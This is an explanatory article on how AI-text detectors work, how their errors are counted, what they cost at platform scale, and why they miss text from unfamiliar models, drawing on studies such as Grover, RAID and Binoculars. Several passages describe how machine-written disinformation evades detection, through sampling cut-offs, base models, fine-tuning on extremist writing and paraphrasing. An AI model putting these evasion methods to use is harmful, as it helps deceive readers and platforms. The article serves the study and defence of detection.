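# The limits of AI-text detectors and the risk of undetected disinformation

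## How do AI-text detectors work, and how are their errors counted?

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a given passage, based on statistical patterns in how such models choose words. Schools, publishers and online platforms use detectors, and some people hope to use them against disinformation, meaning false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. The score doesn't measure whether the passage is true, however. In their *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) warn against using their own commercial detector to decide whether a news text is true, since people write with bad intent too.

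### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detection, a model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37 after the word "President", "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11, and spreads the rest over all other tokens. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

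Models that write from left to right without going back are called autoregressive, and most well-known chatbots belong to this group. A diffusion language model instead starts from a fully masked stretch of text, fills in all the masked positions at once, and then masks and refills the doubtful ones over several steps (Tarım and Onan, 2025, *Can You Detect the Difference?*). The order in which a model produces its words is part of its architecture, the design of the network, and does not indicate the model's size or how its developers trained it.

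The probabilities come from pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user gives it but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which turns it into a chat model. Google DeepMind, for instance, offers its open Gemma 4 family in both forms, in five sizes and two architectures, so a single family contains many generators (the models whose text a detector has to judge).

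### Perplexity, and the two ways to be wrong

Many detectors start from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given language model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms of these add up to −4.16 and average −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. On average, the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens. If the middle two tokens are replaced with less expected ones, so that the probabilities are 0.5, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.25, perplexity rises to about 7.95.

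Language models tend to pick tokens that language models rate as likely, so machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human text. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, a benchmark with more than six million machine-written texts, measured this with a small open model, LLaMA 7B. Human texts averaged 9.09, texts from GPT-4 5.01 and texts from ChatGPT 3.39. But texts from MPT-30B, a base model, averaged 14.0, well above the human figure, while its chat version came in at 7.06. (The MPT averages include some unusual settings for picking tokens, which push perplexity up.)

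The simplest detector would flag every text whose perplexity falls below some value. More generally, a detector computes a score for each text and flags those that score above a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores above a randomly chosen human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that every machine-written text scores above every human-written one.

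Perplexity by itself makes a poor detector. Emi and Spero point out that famous human texts such as the Declaration of Independence are highly predictable to language models because they are in the training data, so a detector can mistake them for machine text. Machine text can also have high perplexity and pass as human. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising to anyone who knows the request, but a detector has only the answer, where "capybara" next to "astrophysics" is a very unlikely pairing. The passage had higher perplexity than the average human text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, describes the direction of the perplexity signal as counter-intuitive for modern models.

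### Zero-shot detectors

A zero-shot detector uses the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to a text, and needs no labelled examples of human and machine writing. The best-known methods, from 2023 and 2024, use some kind of comparison instead of raw perplexity.

DetectGPT, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DetectGPT*, compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. The idea is that a text from a model lies near a local peak of that model's probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely. A person's wording has no such privileged position, and small changes can push its probability up or down. The program masks random two-word spans until it has covered about 15% of the words, lets a second model (T5, which specialises in filling gaps) write something else there, and does this 100 times. The score is

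score = log p(text) − average of log p(altered copies)

and the program then divides it by the spread of the copies' log-probabilities. Say a passage has a log-probability of −200 while its copies average −212 with a standard deviation of 4. The score is 12, or 3 after the division, which points to a machine. In a test on news articles from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method.

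In its standard form, DetectGPT needs probabilities from the model suspected of writing the text, which researchers call a white-box setting. Users could not get these probabilities from ChatGPT. DetectGPT is also slow, because the model has to score all 100 copies from scratch.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does without the copies. At each position in the text, the program uses the model to find which other tokens could have followed the original words before it. A single pass through the model gives the probabilities of all these alternatives, so the program can draw 10,000 alternative versions with almost no extra computation. It subtracts their average log-probability from that of the original text, then divides by their standard deviation to get a score. In the "President" example, "Joe" has a higher log-probability than the average draw, while a word of probability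 0.01 has a much lower one. Over a whole passage, machine texts typically score around 3 and human texts near 0. A set of runs that took DetectGPT about 22 hours took Fast-DetectGPT four minutes.

Fast-DetectGPT also did better than DetectGPT in the black-box setting, where the generator is unknown or closed and another model has to be used in its place. On texts from ChatGPT and GPT-4, its AUROC was 0.93, against 0.72 for DetectGPT. Using a substitute model assumes that language models resemble one another because they all learned from huge amounts of human text.

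Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, deals with the capybara directly. It divides the log-perplexity of the text by a second quantity, the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another model at the same positions:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity of the two models

The denominator estimates how much surprise to expect from any machine writing in this context. If the subject is odd, the numerator and denominator both rise and the ratio stays the same. A person's word choices should be more surprising than the disagreement between the two models can account for, so here a *low* score points to a machine. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B, a base model, and its chat version. The capybara passage, which DetectGPT had failed to flag, scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, and so counted as machine-written.

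All these tests used generators that are now several years old, but the ideas are still in use. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (November 2026) proposes another zero-shot method based on a discrepancy under perturbation.

### Trained detectors

The other main approach is to train a neural network on many texts labeled "human" or "machine" so that it learns the differences itself. Developers usually start from a pre-trained model. Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, also served as the basis for a detector of them. OpenAI built a classifier of this sort and withdrew it in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

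Emi and Spero report that they gathered about 28 million human documents to train the first version of Pangram, all from 2021 or earlier, before machine text was common. For each human text they used in training, they had a language model write a "mirror", a text of the same kind, on the same topic and about the same length. The mirror of a two-star restaurant review, for example, was another two-star review of the same restaurant. Without this step, the network could learn to recognise typical topics or lengths instead of machine writing.

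Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per type of text, and even a million examples did not raise it above 98%, because nearly all of them were too easy for the network to learn from. So Emi and Spero ran the half-finished detector over their pool of human texts, collected the ones it wrongly flagged, had a language model write mirrors for these, added both to the training set and trained again. They repeated the cycle for as long as it helped. On human texts kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. These are the maker's own numbers, but they show that the choice of examples mattered more than the network, which was fairly ordinary.

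GPTZero has moved in the same direction. Its original version relied on perplexity and on burstiness, the variation of perplexity from sentence to sentence. It is often still described that way, for example by the research organisation Epoch AI alongside a test of detector versions from June 2026. According to a paper by its developers, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), it is now a trained deep-learning classifier that sorts texts into human, AI and mixed. These categories remove an ambiguity in older tools, where a score of 50% could mean that a machine wrote half the text or that the tool was undecided about all of it.

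Most of the detectors people encounter in 2026 are trained classifiers, including the three that Epoch AI tested: Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), which ran Pangram on whole books, reports that the publishing platform Substack uses it too. Watermarking is a different method that requires the provider's cooperation, because the provider has to build a hidden signal into its model's output.

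### Chat models as judges

One can also ask a chat model whether a human or a machine wrote a text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models. Each model wrote 1,000 texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words. Each then judged all 15,000 of these texts and 1,000 human texts, answering "human" or "machine" and giving a reason.

Error rates depended heavily on the age of the model used as the judge. Models from 2023 and early 2024 classified almost every text as human and missed more than 80% of the machine texts. The next generation, from 2024–25, missed 40–48% and wrongly flagged 36.5% of the human texts. The 2026 models missed 6–13% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the human ones. They did worst on texts from their own generation. Models were not consistently better at detecting their own writing than other models' writing.

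*Detecting the Machine* reports a consistent finding that prompting a chat model works less well than using a trained detector, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. Yuan and colleagues did not run trained detectors on their texts, so it is unclear how much of that gap the newest chat models have closed. The reasons chat models give for their answers also deserve little trust. Mixtral, one of the older models, mentioned coherence and smooth transitions in 83% of its explanations when it correctly identified machine text, and in 86% when it mistook machine text for human writing.

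### Why "99% accurate" says so little

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and it lumps the two kinds of error together. Suppose three detectors each judge the same 1,000 human and 9,000 machine texts, and each makes 100 mistakes:

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 99% | 0% | 1.1% |
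| B | 10 | 90 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| C | 100 | 0 | 99% | 10% | 0% |

A teacher could perhaps accept A, but C would accuse one honest student in ten. Lopsided test sets like this one are common. Without its deliberate distortions, the RAID benchmark has about 509,000 machine texts and 15,000 human ones, so a program that flagged every text as machine-written would be 97% accurate on it.

For this reason, Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of the human texts, then report how many machine texts it catches rather than its plain accuracy. Fixing the false positive rate makes detectors comparable, and it showed that some high advertised accuracies came from a very loose threshold. No setting brought ZeroGPT's false positive rate below 16.9%. Even 5% is generous compared with the 1% that Adam and colleagues use to compare open-source detectors, or the 0.01% that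 Hans and colleagues use.

AUROC can mislead in a similar way. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.95 but perform very differently at low false positive rates. In the first, 5% of machine texts score below every human text and the rest score above every human text, so it can catch 95% of machine texts with no false positives. In the second, 5% of human texts score above every machine text, so it catches no machine texts if its false positive rate is limited to 1%. Hans and colleagues found that, in practice, AUROC was often uncorrelated with the detection rate at false positive rates below 1%.

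Published figures are sometimes inconsistent. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts, misses 0.3396% of machine texts and has an AUROC of 0.9916. These three numbers cannot all describe the same score on the same texts. If more than 99.6% of machine texts score above a threshold that almost no human text crosses, then a random machine text will score higher than a random human text more than 99.6% of the time, so the AUROC must be above 0.996.

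A detector's false positive rate also varies with the type of human text. Pangram's *model card* lists rates from 0.01% for Amazon reviews to 0.49% for poetry. The rate is 0.02% for English academic writing and 0.17% for academic writing that has gone through Google Translate, but the translated group has only 600 texts, so 0.17% is a single error.

Error rates also depend heavily on what counts as an error. Epoch AI treated a "mixed" verdict on a wholly machine-written text as a miss. Counting such verdicts as detections would have lowered Pangram's false negative rate on texts that imitate a particular author from 10.1% to 6.1%. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025) tested four detectors under different definitions of permitted writing. When only wholly human essays counted as permitted, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.94. When essays written by a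 student and then revised by a language model also counted as permitted, the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate dropped for all four, often to nearly zero.

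## Does a good detector have to be as expensive as the model it detects?

A small, cheap model can detect text from a much larger one, as long as its developers have recent samples of the larger model's writing. The contrary view comes mainly from a 2019 study of Grover, a fake-news generator, in which the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself. If that were true in general, anyone trying to catch machine-written disinformation would first need a model about as big as the one used to write it.

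### The Grover study

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, wanted to know what a propagandist with a good language model could do, so they built one. Given a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", a date and the name of a news site, Grover writes a matching article. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news, in three sizes: 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training. The more it has, the more computation it takes to train and run.)

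They then turned several language models into detectors by adding a small layer to each that outputs "human" or "machine". They trained each detector on 10,000 news articles, 5,000 by people and 5,000 by Grover. The test set of 8,000 articles had the same even split, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They compared Grover with two outside models. GPT-2, from OpenAI, has the same architecture as Grover but was trained on general web pages. BERT, from Google, uses the words on both sides of each position rather than writing from left to right.

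| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy on text from Grover 1.5B | On text from Grover 355M | On text from Grover 124M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
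| FastText (counts of short word sequences) | 11 million | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

A Grover detector of the same size as the generator was right about 90% of the time. When the generator was larger than the detector, accuracy fell to around 80% or below, and no detector other than Grover scored much above 70% against the largest Grover generator. Zellers and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by using, for each pairing, the generation settings that made the text hardest to detect.

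The paper's explanation is based on how a model picks its words. An occasional very unlikely token can derail a machine-written text, so programs often exclude such tokens. With a cut-off of 0.96, the program picks only from the most likely tokens that together hold 96% of the probability, and never from the remaining 4%, the "tail". People do use words from the tail. If Grover's probabilities were exactly right for human writing, a person would have a 1.7% chance (0.96^100) of avoiding the tail for 100 tokens in a row. For a 500-token article, the chance would be about one in 700 million. A long text with no tokens from the tail is therefore almost certainly machine-written.

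But every model has its own probabilities and so its own tail. A detector that shares the generator's probabilities can locate the cut-off exactly, while BERT can locate it only roughly. Removing the cut-off does not prevent detection either, because Grover's text then drifts further from human language as the article gets longer, and its perplexity rises above that of human text. Detection was hardest with a cut-off between 0.94 and 0.98.

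Training Grover-Mega cost only about $25,000, for two weeks on 256 cores of Google's AI chips at $0.30 per core-hour, and collecting the news articles cost another $10,000. Yet the result seemed to tie the defender's costs to the attacker's. An attacker who pre-trained a model ten times as large would force defenders to do the same, unless someone gave them a comparable model. Zellers and colleagues therefore argued that developers should release their generators, because keeping them private would leave "little recourse against adversarial attacks". They shared Grover with other researchers. Later that year, OpenAI gave a similar reason for publishing the largest version of GPT-2, saying it wanted to help others detect the model's output.

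### A near best case

The winning detector was unusually similar to the model it had to detect. Zellers and colleagues built the detector from Grover after 700,000 training steps, and the generator was the same network after 800,000. They used different checkpoints to reduce the overlap in parameters, but the two models still shared an architecture, training data and most of their training. A real defender could match the generator this closely only if the attacker used a public model without changing it.

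The accuracy figures also support the explanation less than they seem to. Zellers and colleagues suggest that a left-to-right generator calls for a left-to-right detector. GPT-2 works from left to right and has exactly Grover's architecture, but it beat BERT-Large by only two points at detecting text from the largest Grover, and did worse than BERT-Large on text from the two smaller ones. BERT had some extra training on news, which makes this comparison less clear. Grover-Large, which has the same architecture and size as this GPT-2, did nine points better than it. The advantage probably came from Grover's training data and the shared training run, not from the order in which it reads words.

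The detector also did not need the attacker's exact model. Zellers and colleagues mention in a footnote that Grover, trained to detect only its own articles, was 96% accurate on news from the largest GPT-2, which a different organisation had trained on different data.

OpenAI published a more direct challenge within months. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) built a detector from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that does not generate text and splits words into tokens differently from GPT-2. They tried versions with 125 and 356 million parameters. The detector recognised text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, and RoBERTa consistently did better than a GPT-2 of equal size with the same kind of extra training. They called this "in part contrary" to the Grover result. Their explanation is that a model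 built only to judge can use the words on both sides of each position, which a left-to-right generator can't do.

OpenAI's 95% isn't directly comparable with Grover's 91.6%, because the OpenAI study used web text and the Grover study used news, and the text was generated with different settings. Comparing detectors within each study is more informative, and in OpenAI's study the matched detector was less accurate than the unmatched one.

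Solaiman and colleagues also tested a simple statistical classifier that only counts words and pairs of words, which takes almost no compute. It was right 93% of the time when GPT-2 chose each token from its 40 most likely candidates, while a threshold on GPT-2's own probabilities was right 83% to 85% of the time. But the classifier's accuracy dropped to 74% when GPT-2 could use its whole vocabulary, a setting the attacker controls.

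Another problem with releasing a generator to help defenders is that an attacker can train the public model further on other material. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute did this with GPT-2, using collections of extremist writing, and Solaiman and colleagues report that the Grover detector then caught only a small percentage of the output. The detector still flagged almost no human text, so a few flags among many posts from one network of accounts could raise suspicion. But having the original model was no longer enough to catch individual texts.

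### Small models as detectors

*Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of model size more systematically than earlier work. It used 23 open models with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters to detect text from 16 generators. The main score came from DetectGPT, which compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. On text from GPT-4, OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.90. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT reached only 0.71, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, 0.65. Across all the generators, OPT-125M averaged 0.92 and the larger OPT model 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

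Small language models made better detectors than large ones because they gave human writing clearly lower scores than machine writing. The large models predicted human writing so well that it also scored high, often as high as text from other models. A generator was often still the best detector of its own text, but not by much. The largest GPT-2, for example, reached 0.98 in detecting its own output, against 0.93 for OPT-125M.

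"Smaller is better" is too strong a conclusion. With a simpler score, the average log-probability of the tokens, the small and the large OPT both reached 0.94 on GPT-4 text. Small models did outperform large ones on text from small generators, but the generators that matter now are large. The full detector was also larger than the small OPT alone. According to the preprint, *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters wrote the altered copies, and smaller versions of T5 made the detector worse. Each test pool had 300 human and 300 machine texts, too few to measure the very low false positive rates that large-scale use requires.

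The evidence on trained detectors is stronger and more recent. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018. The models ranged from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to models from August 2026. Their detector was the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa, the smaller of the two that OpenAI had tried in 2019. They trained it on 3,164 human abstracts and the same number of rewrites, and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of human abstracts.

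When the training examples came from the same model as the text under test, the detector caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. Seven years after Grover, a 2019-era network can recognise text from the GPT-5 series after training on a few thousand examples. The test covered only one journal, one language and one way of asking for the rewrite, and the detector had trained on exactly that kind of text. But the result is hard to reconcile with a rule that a detector has to match the generator in size or cost.

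### Does a model recognise its own writing?

Chat models used as judges offer another way to test the Grover idea. If a model were the best detector of its own text, each judge should do best on text it wrote itself. Yuan and colleagues collected 233,428 usable judgements from 15 models, and no judge had its best result on its own text. Compared with their results on other models of the same generation, four judges did significantly better on their own text and three did significantly worse. The differences ranged from 8 points better for MiMo V2.5 Pro to 11 points worse for DeepSeek-V3. An earlier study of six models had found a clear advantage for self-detection, but this larger study did not.

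Performance depended on how recent the judge was. The average F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts that a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, rose from 22.8% for the oldest generation to 52.5% for the next and 93.1% for the 2026 models. Each test set was half human and half machine text, so a program that flagged every text would score 66.7%, which is higher than the average for either of the first two generations.

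The 2026 figure comes from easy conditions. The prompts were plain requests, such as to discuss the ideal gas law, and did not ask the writer to sound human or avoid detection. The human texts came from a public 2024 dataset, which the newest models may have been trained on. The experiment also differs from Grover's because a chat model that answers "human" or "machine" doesn't compare the text with its own token probabilities, so the study can't rule out that direct access to them would still help. It does show that asking the suspected model is not an easy way to detect its text. A good judge doesn't have to match the writer, but it does have to be a recent chat model, which costs far more per text than a small classifier.

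### Running a detector on 100 million posts a day

A platform that checks 100 million posts a day with Binoculars would spend roughly $1,750 a day, assuming that each post is 300 tokens long and an AI chip rents for $3 an hour. Those posts contain 30 billion tokens. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token. Binoculars runs two models with about 7 billion parameters each, so it needs 2 × 14 billion = 28 billion operations per token, or 8.4 × 10^20 a day. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would need 2.1 million seconds, or about 580 hours, to process a day's posts, so the platform would need about 24 chips running around the clock.

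The same assumptions give these figures for other detectors:

| Detector | Operations per token | Chip-hours a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier with 125 million parameters | 0.25 billion | 5 | $16 |
| 23 such classifiers side by side | 5.75 billion | 120 | $360 |
| Two models with 7 billion parameters | 28 billion | 580 | $1,750 |
| One model with 100 billion parameters | 200 billion | 4,200 | $12,500 |
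| DetectGPT with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 altered copies | 1,414 billion | 29,000 | $88,000 |

The estimate leaves out engineers, storage and spare capacity for busy hours. It is too low for the smallest models, which rarely keep a chip fully busy, and for DetectGPT, because it doesn't include generating the copies. A chat model that explains its verdict would also cost more than the figure in the 100-billion-parameter row. Even if some of these figures are too low by a factor of ten, a large platform could afford most of them. The method affects the cost as much as the size of the model does. DetectGPT costs about 100 times as much as a single pass through the same network.

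The price of a commercial detection service differs from the cost of running a detector. *Pangram 4 alternatives*, by the software company eesel AI, lists automated access to Pangram's detector at $0.50 per 1,000 words, 7.5 times the per-word price of Pangram's $20 subscription. *I tested 7 AI writing detection tools in 2026*, also by eesel AI, lists GPTZero's entry-level developer plan at $45 a month for 300,000 words, or $0.15 per 1,000. A teacher with 100 essays of 1,000 words would pay $50 for automated access to Pangram, or less than $7 at the subscription rate. At about 210 words per post, the platform would pay $10.5 million a day at Pangram's automated-access price and over $3 million at GPTZero's.

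A platform of that size would not pay list prices, and could negotiate or run its own detector. Smaller organisations have less choice, because the free tools are often much worse. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human texts.

### Checking what the detector flags

Zellers and colleagues wanted platforms to scan news articles automatically, much as YouTube scans uploaded videos, but they insisted on keeping people involved because a detector can flag real news. Paying those people adds to the cost of detection. If the detector flags 1% of the 100 million posts and a reviewer spends two minutes on each flagged post, the work takes about 33,000 hours a day. That requires more than 4,000 people on eight-hour shifts and, at $20 an hour, costs about $670,000 a day. If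 the detector flags only 0.1%, review still costs about $67,000 a day, some 38 times as much as running the two 7-billion-parameter models.

Two minutes may not be enough, either. In a 2019 experiment that Solaiman and colleagues describe, untrained readers distinguished human from machine text with 54% accuracy, or 72% when a program highlighted the unlikely words. Today's machine text is presumably harder to identify. A reviewer would have to look at other evidence, such as the account's history, its connections and the timing of its posts, and that takes longer.

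Review is therefore the largest expense in daily use. A platform can reduce it by raising the threshold or checking only posts that reach many people, but it will then miss more AI-written text.

### Keeping the detector current

The resource that most limits detectors now is recent text whose origin is certain. Without it, a cheap, fast detector misses text from the newest models, however much the platform spends on chips and reviewers.

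Retraining itself takes little computing power. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, report that their small detectors trained in about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, ran all their experiments on two consumer graphics cards.

Machine-written examples are not expensive either, at least for one kind of text. Nakajima and Mizuno requested 4,000 rewrites of up to 250 words from each model, which is at most a million words, or roughly 1.4 million tokens. Even at an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, these would cost about $70, plus the cost of any preliminary steps the model takes. A general-purpose detector needs more variety, and repeating this for 20 kinds of text in each of 10 languages would cost around $14,000 per model.

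Developers then have to repeat this work as new models appear. The 23 models in the study came out over 38 months, about one every seven weeks. They came from only three companies and didn't include the lighter versions those companies also sell. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Anthropic's Claude models because of the company's requirements on the use of their output. So a developer may also need permission, which it can't always get by paying.

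A detector needs training text from many model families, not just more text from the same few. Pu and colleagues kept the training set at 12,000 texts but drew them from a growing number of families, then tested the detector on a family outside the training set. Going from two families to five raised accuracy from 73.1% to 83.2% on Meta's OPT models, and from 54.7% to 64.5% on Google's FLAN-T5. The training text should also include older models. In *LLMTrace* (2025), a collection of texts for training and testing detectors, newer generators were if anything easier to detect, most likely because the training set contained plenty of text from modern commercial models and little from small, older ones.

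A developer could try to save money by skipping some detector updates. For 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor from the same company, a detector that Nakajima and Mizuno had trained only on the earlier models still caught at least 85% of the new model's rewrites. But it caught only 26.6% of the rewrites from GPT-5 and 3.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. A large change in vocabulary may be a warning sign, since these were also the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. Comparing word frequencies takes only a sample of the new model's text. But with only two failures, nobody knows yet how well the warning will work for future models.

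Even a developer with examples from every model faces a trade-off between missing AI text and flagging human text. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the AI text, but the false-positive rate rose from about 1% for one detector to 11.9% for all 23. A single detector with the same amount of training text, drawn from all 23 models, flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. With stricter thresholds, the 23 detectors had a similarly low false-positive rate but missed one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

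Zero-shot detectors avoid the cost of retraining, and some hold up well as models change. *WaveDetect* (2026), which introduces a trained detector, reports that Binoculars separated human from machine text about as well as its own detector across successive versions of GPT-4 and Claude, though Binoculars' results often varied more. But on the scientific abstracts, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, used off the shelf, missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from each of the 23 models.

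Commercial developers have the staff to keep up with new models, but it takes them time. After OpenAI released GPT 5.4 on March 5, 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's scientific abstracts as wholly or partly machine-written. A new version of Pangram in May did much better. Before that update, the company had reported catching 99.5% of GPT 5.4 text. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but it may be the length of the texts or an unusual prompt.

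Human training text is harder to keep current than AI text. Developers can always generate more text with a new model, but they can no longer assume that a person wrote a recent web page. Most therefore train on human text from before 2022, which is becoming outdated. Ren and colleagues tested the effect of outdated text by training a detector on abstracts from 2010 and running it on later ones, all from before chatbots. It correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020. Both figures are low because single sentences are difficult to judge, but the decline means that a detector with outdated examples misclassifies more human writing as time passes.

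The alternative is to pay people to write and make sure that they don't use a chatbot. At an assumed 20 cents a word, a million words would cost $200,000, nearly 3,000 times the estimate above for the same amount of machine text. What people write for a fee may also differ from what they write otherwise. Ren and colleagues discussed the problem with prominent companies in the field and learned of no other solution.

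## Why do detectors miss text from models they were not built for?

Detectors rely on differences between particular machine texts and particular human texts, not on a general test for machine authorship. Those differences change with the generator, its settings, the subject and even the page layout. Researchers call it a distribution shift when the texts a detector is used on differ from those used to build it.

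People often attribute these failures to a new model's "architecture", but they use the word for four different things: the model's family, such as GPT or Mistral; whether it is a base model or has had chat training; the settings for picking tokens; and the order in which it produces words. Strictly speaking, only the order of generation is architecture, and it has the least evidence as a cause of these failures.

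### The RAID benchmark

Dugan and colleagues designed RAID to cover many model families, both kinds of training and several sampling settings in one test. They collected about 2,000 human texts in each of eight categories, including news, recipes, poems and Reddit posts. For each text, they gave 11 generators a plain prompt based on its title, such as a request to write the abstract of a paper with that title. Varying the settings and altering the texts in 11 ways brought the total to more than six million texts. They then ran 12 existing detectors, eight open and four commercial, without training any of them on RAID.

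The table gives the percentage of unaltered machine texts that five of these detectors caught, with thresholds that flag 5% of human texts.

| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral base | Mistral chat | MPT base | MPT chat | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on GPT-2 text | 96.3 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 47.6 | 60.5 | 52.6 | 41.6 | 56.7 |
| GPTZero | 38.8 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 28.9 | 95.6 | 24.8 | 85.9 | 66.5 |
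| Originality.ai | 99.1 | 98.2 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 95.5 | 58.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 96.1 | 73.9 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| Binoculars | 68.9 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 91.7 | 45.2 | 70.8 | 79.6 |

The commercial tools tested were 2024 versions. The figures also somewhat overstate how well the detectors would perform in real use, because Dugan and colleagues set each threshold with RAID's own human texts. Someone who checks unfamiliar material usually has no comparable sample of human writing.

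### Model family

OpenAI built the RoBERTa classifier in the first row in 2019, with GPT-2 as the only generator in its training data. It caught 96.3% of GPT-2 text but only 33.8% of GPT-4 text. That drop has several possible causes, since GPT-4 is also far larger than GPT-2 and has had chat training. Comparing GPT-2 with the Mistral base model leaves fewer possible causes, because both are base models and Dugan and colleagues ran them with the same four settings. The classifier caught only 47.6% of the Mistral text, so moving to a newer and somewhat larger model family was enough to halve its detection rate.

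The kind of text can matter as much as the model family. RADAR, an open detector trained against a paraphrasing program, caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles in one part of the test but only 0.4% of its reviews.

Zero-shot detectors don't learn from examples of machine text, so they can't become tied to one generator in this way. But their performance still depends on how closely the scoring model, which computes the probabilities, resembles the model that wrote the text. *kNNProxy* (2026) tests ways of adjusting the scoring model to match the suspected source. On one collection of texts, Binoculars had an average AUROC of about 0.974 without adjustment. The paper's own method raised it to 0.990, so the mismatch had lowered performance only slightly. An earlier method did more harm than the mismatch, lowering the average to 0.866.

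### Base models and chat models

All 12 detectors in RAID caught more text from the chat version of Mistral than from the base version. All 12 also caught more text from Cohere's chat model than from its base model, and nine did so for MPT. GPTZero had the largest gap on Mistral, catching 95.6% of the chat text and 28.9% of the base text.

The two Mistral versions have the same architecture, size and pre-training, so those can't explain the gap. Chat training seems to make a model's writing more uniform and predictable. As with MPT, the chat version's text had a lower average perplexity than the base version's, 4.31 against 7.74. Developers of detectors probably also had more chat text to train on. Dugan and colleagues suggest that GPTZero's pattern of hits and misses reveals which generators its training data came from.

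Students mostly use chatbots, so poor detection of base models matters little to schools. It matters more for disinformation, because a propagandist can run an open base model or fine-tune one on social media posts.

### Sampling settings

A program can choose the model's most likely next token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw at random so that a token with a 10% probability comes up one time in ten. Greedy text is more predictable, and all types of detectors in RAID caught more of it than of randomly drawn text.

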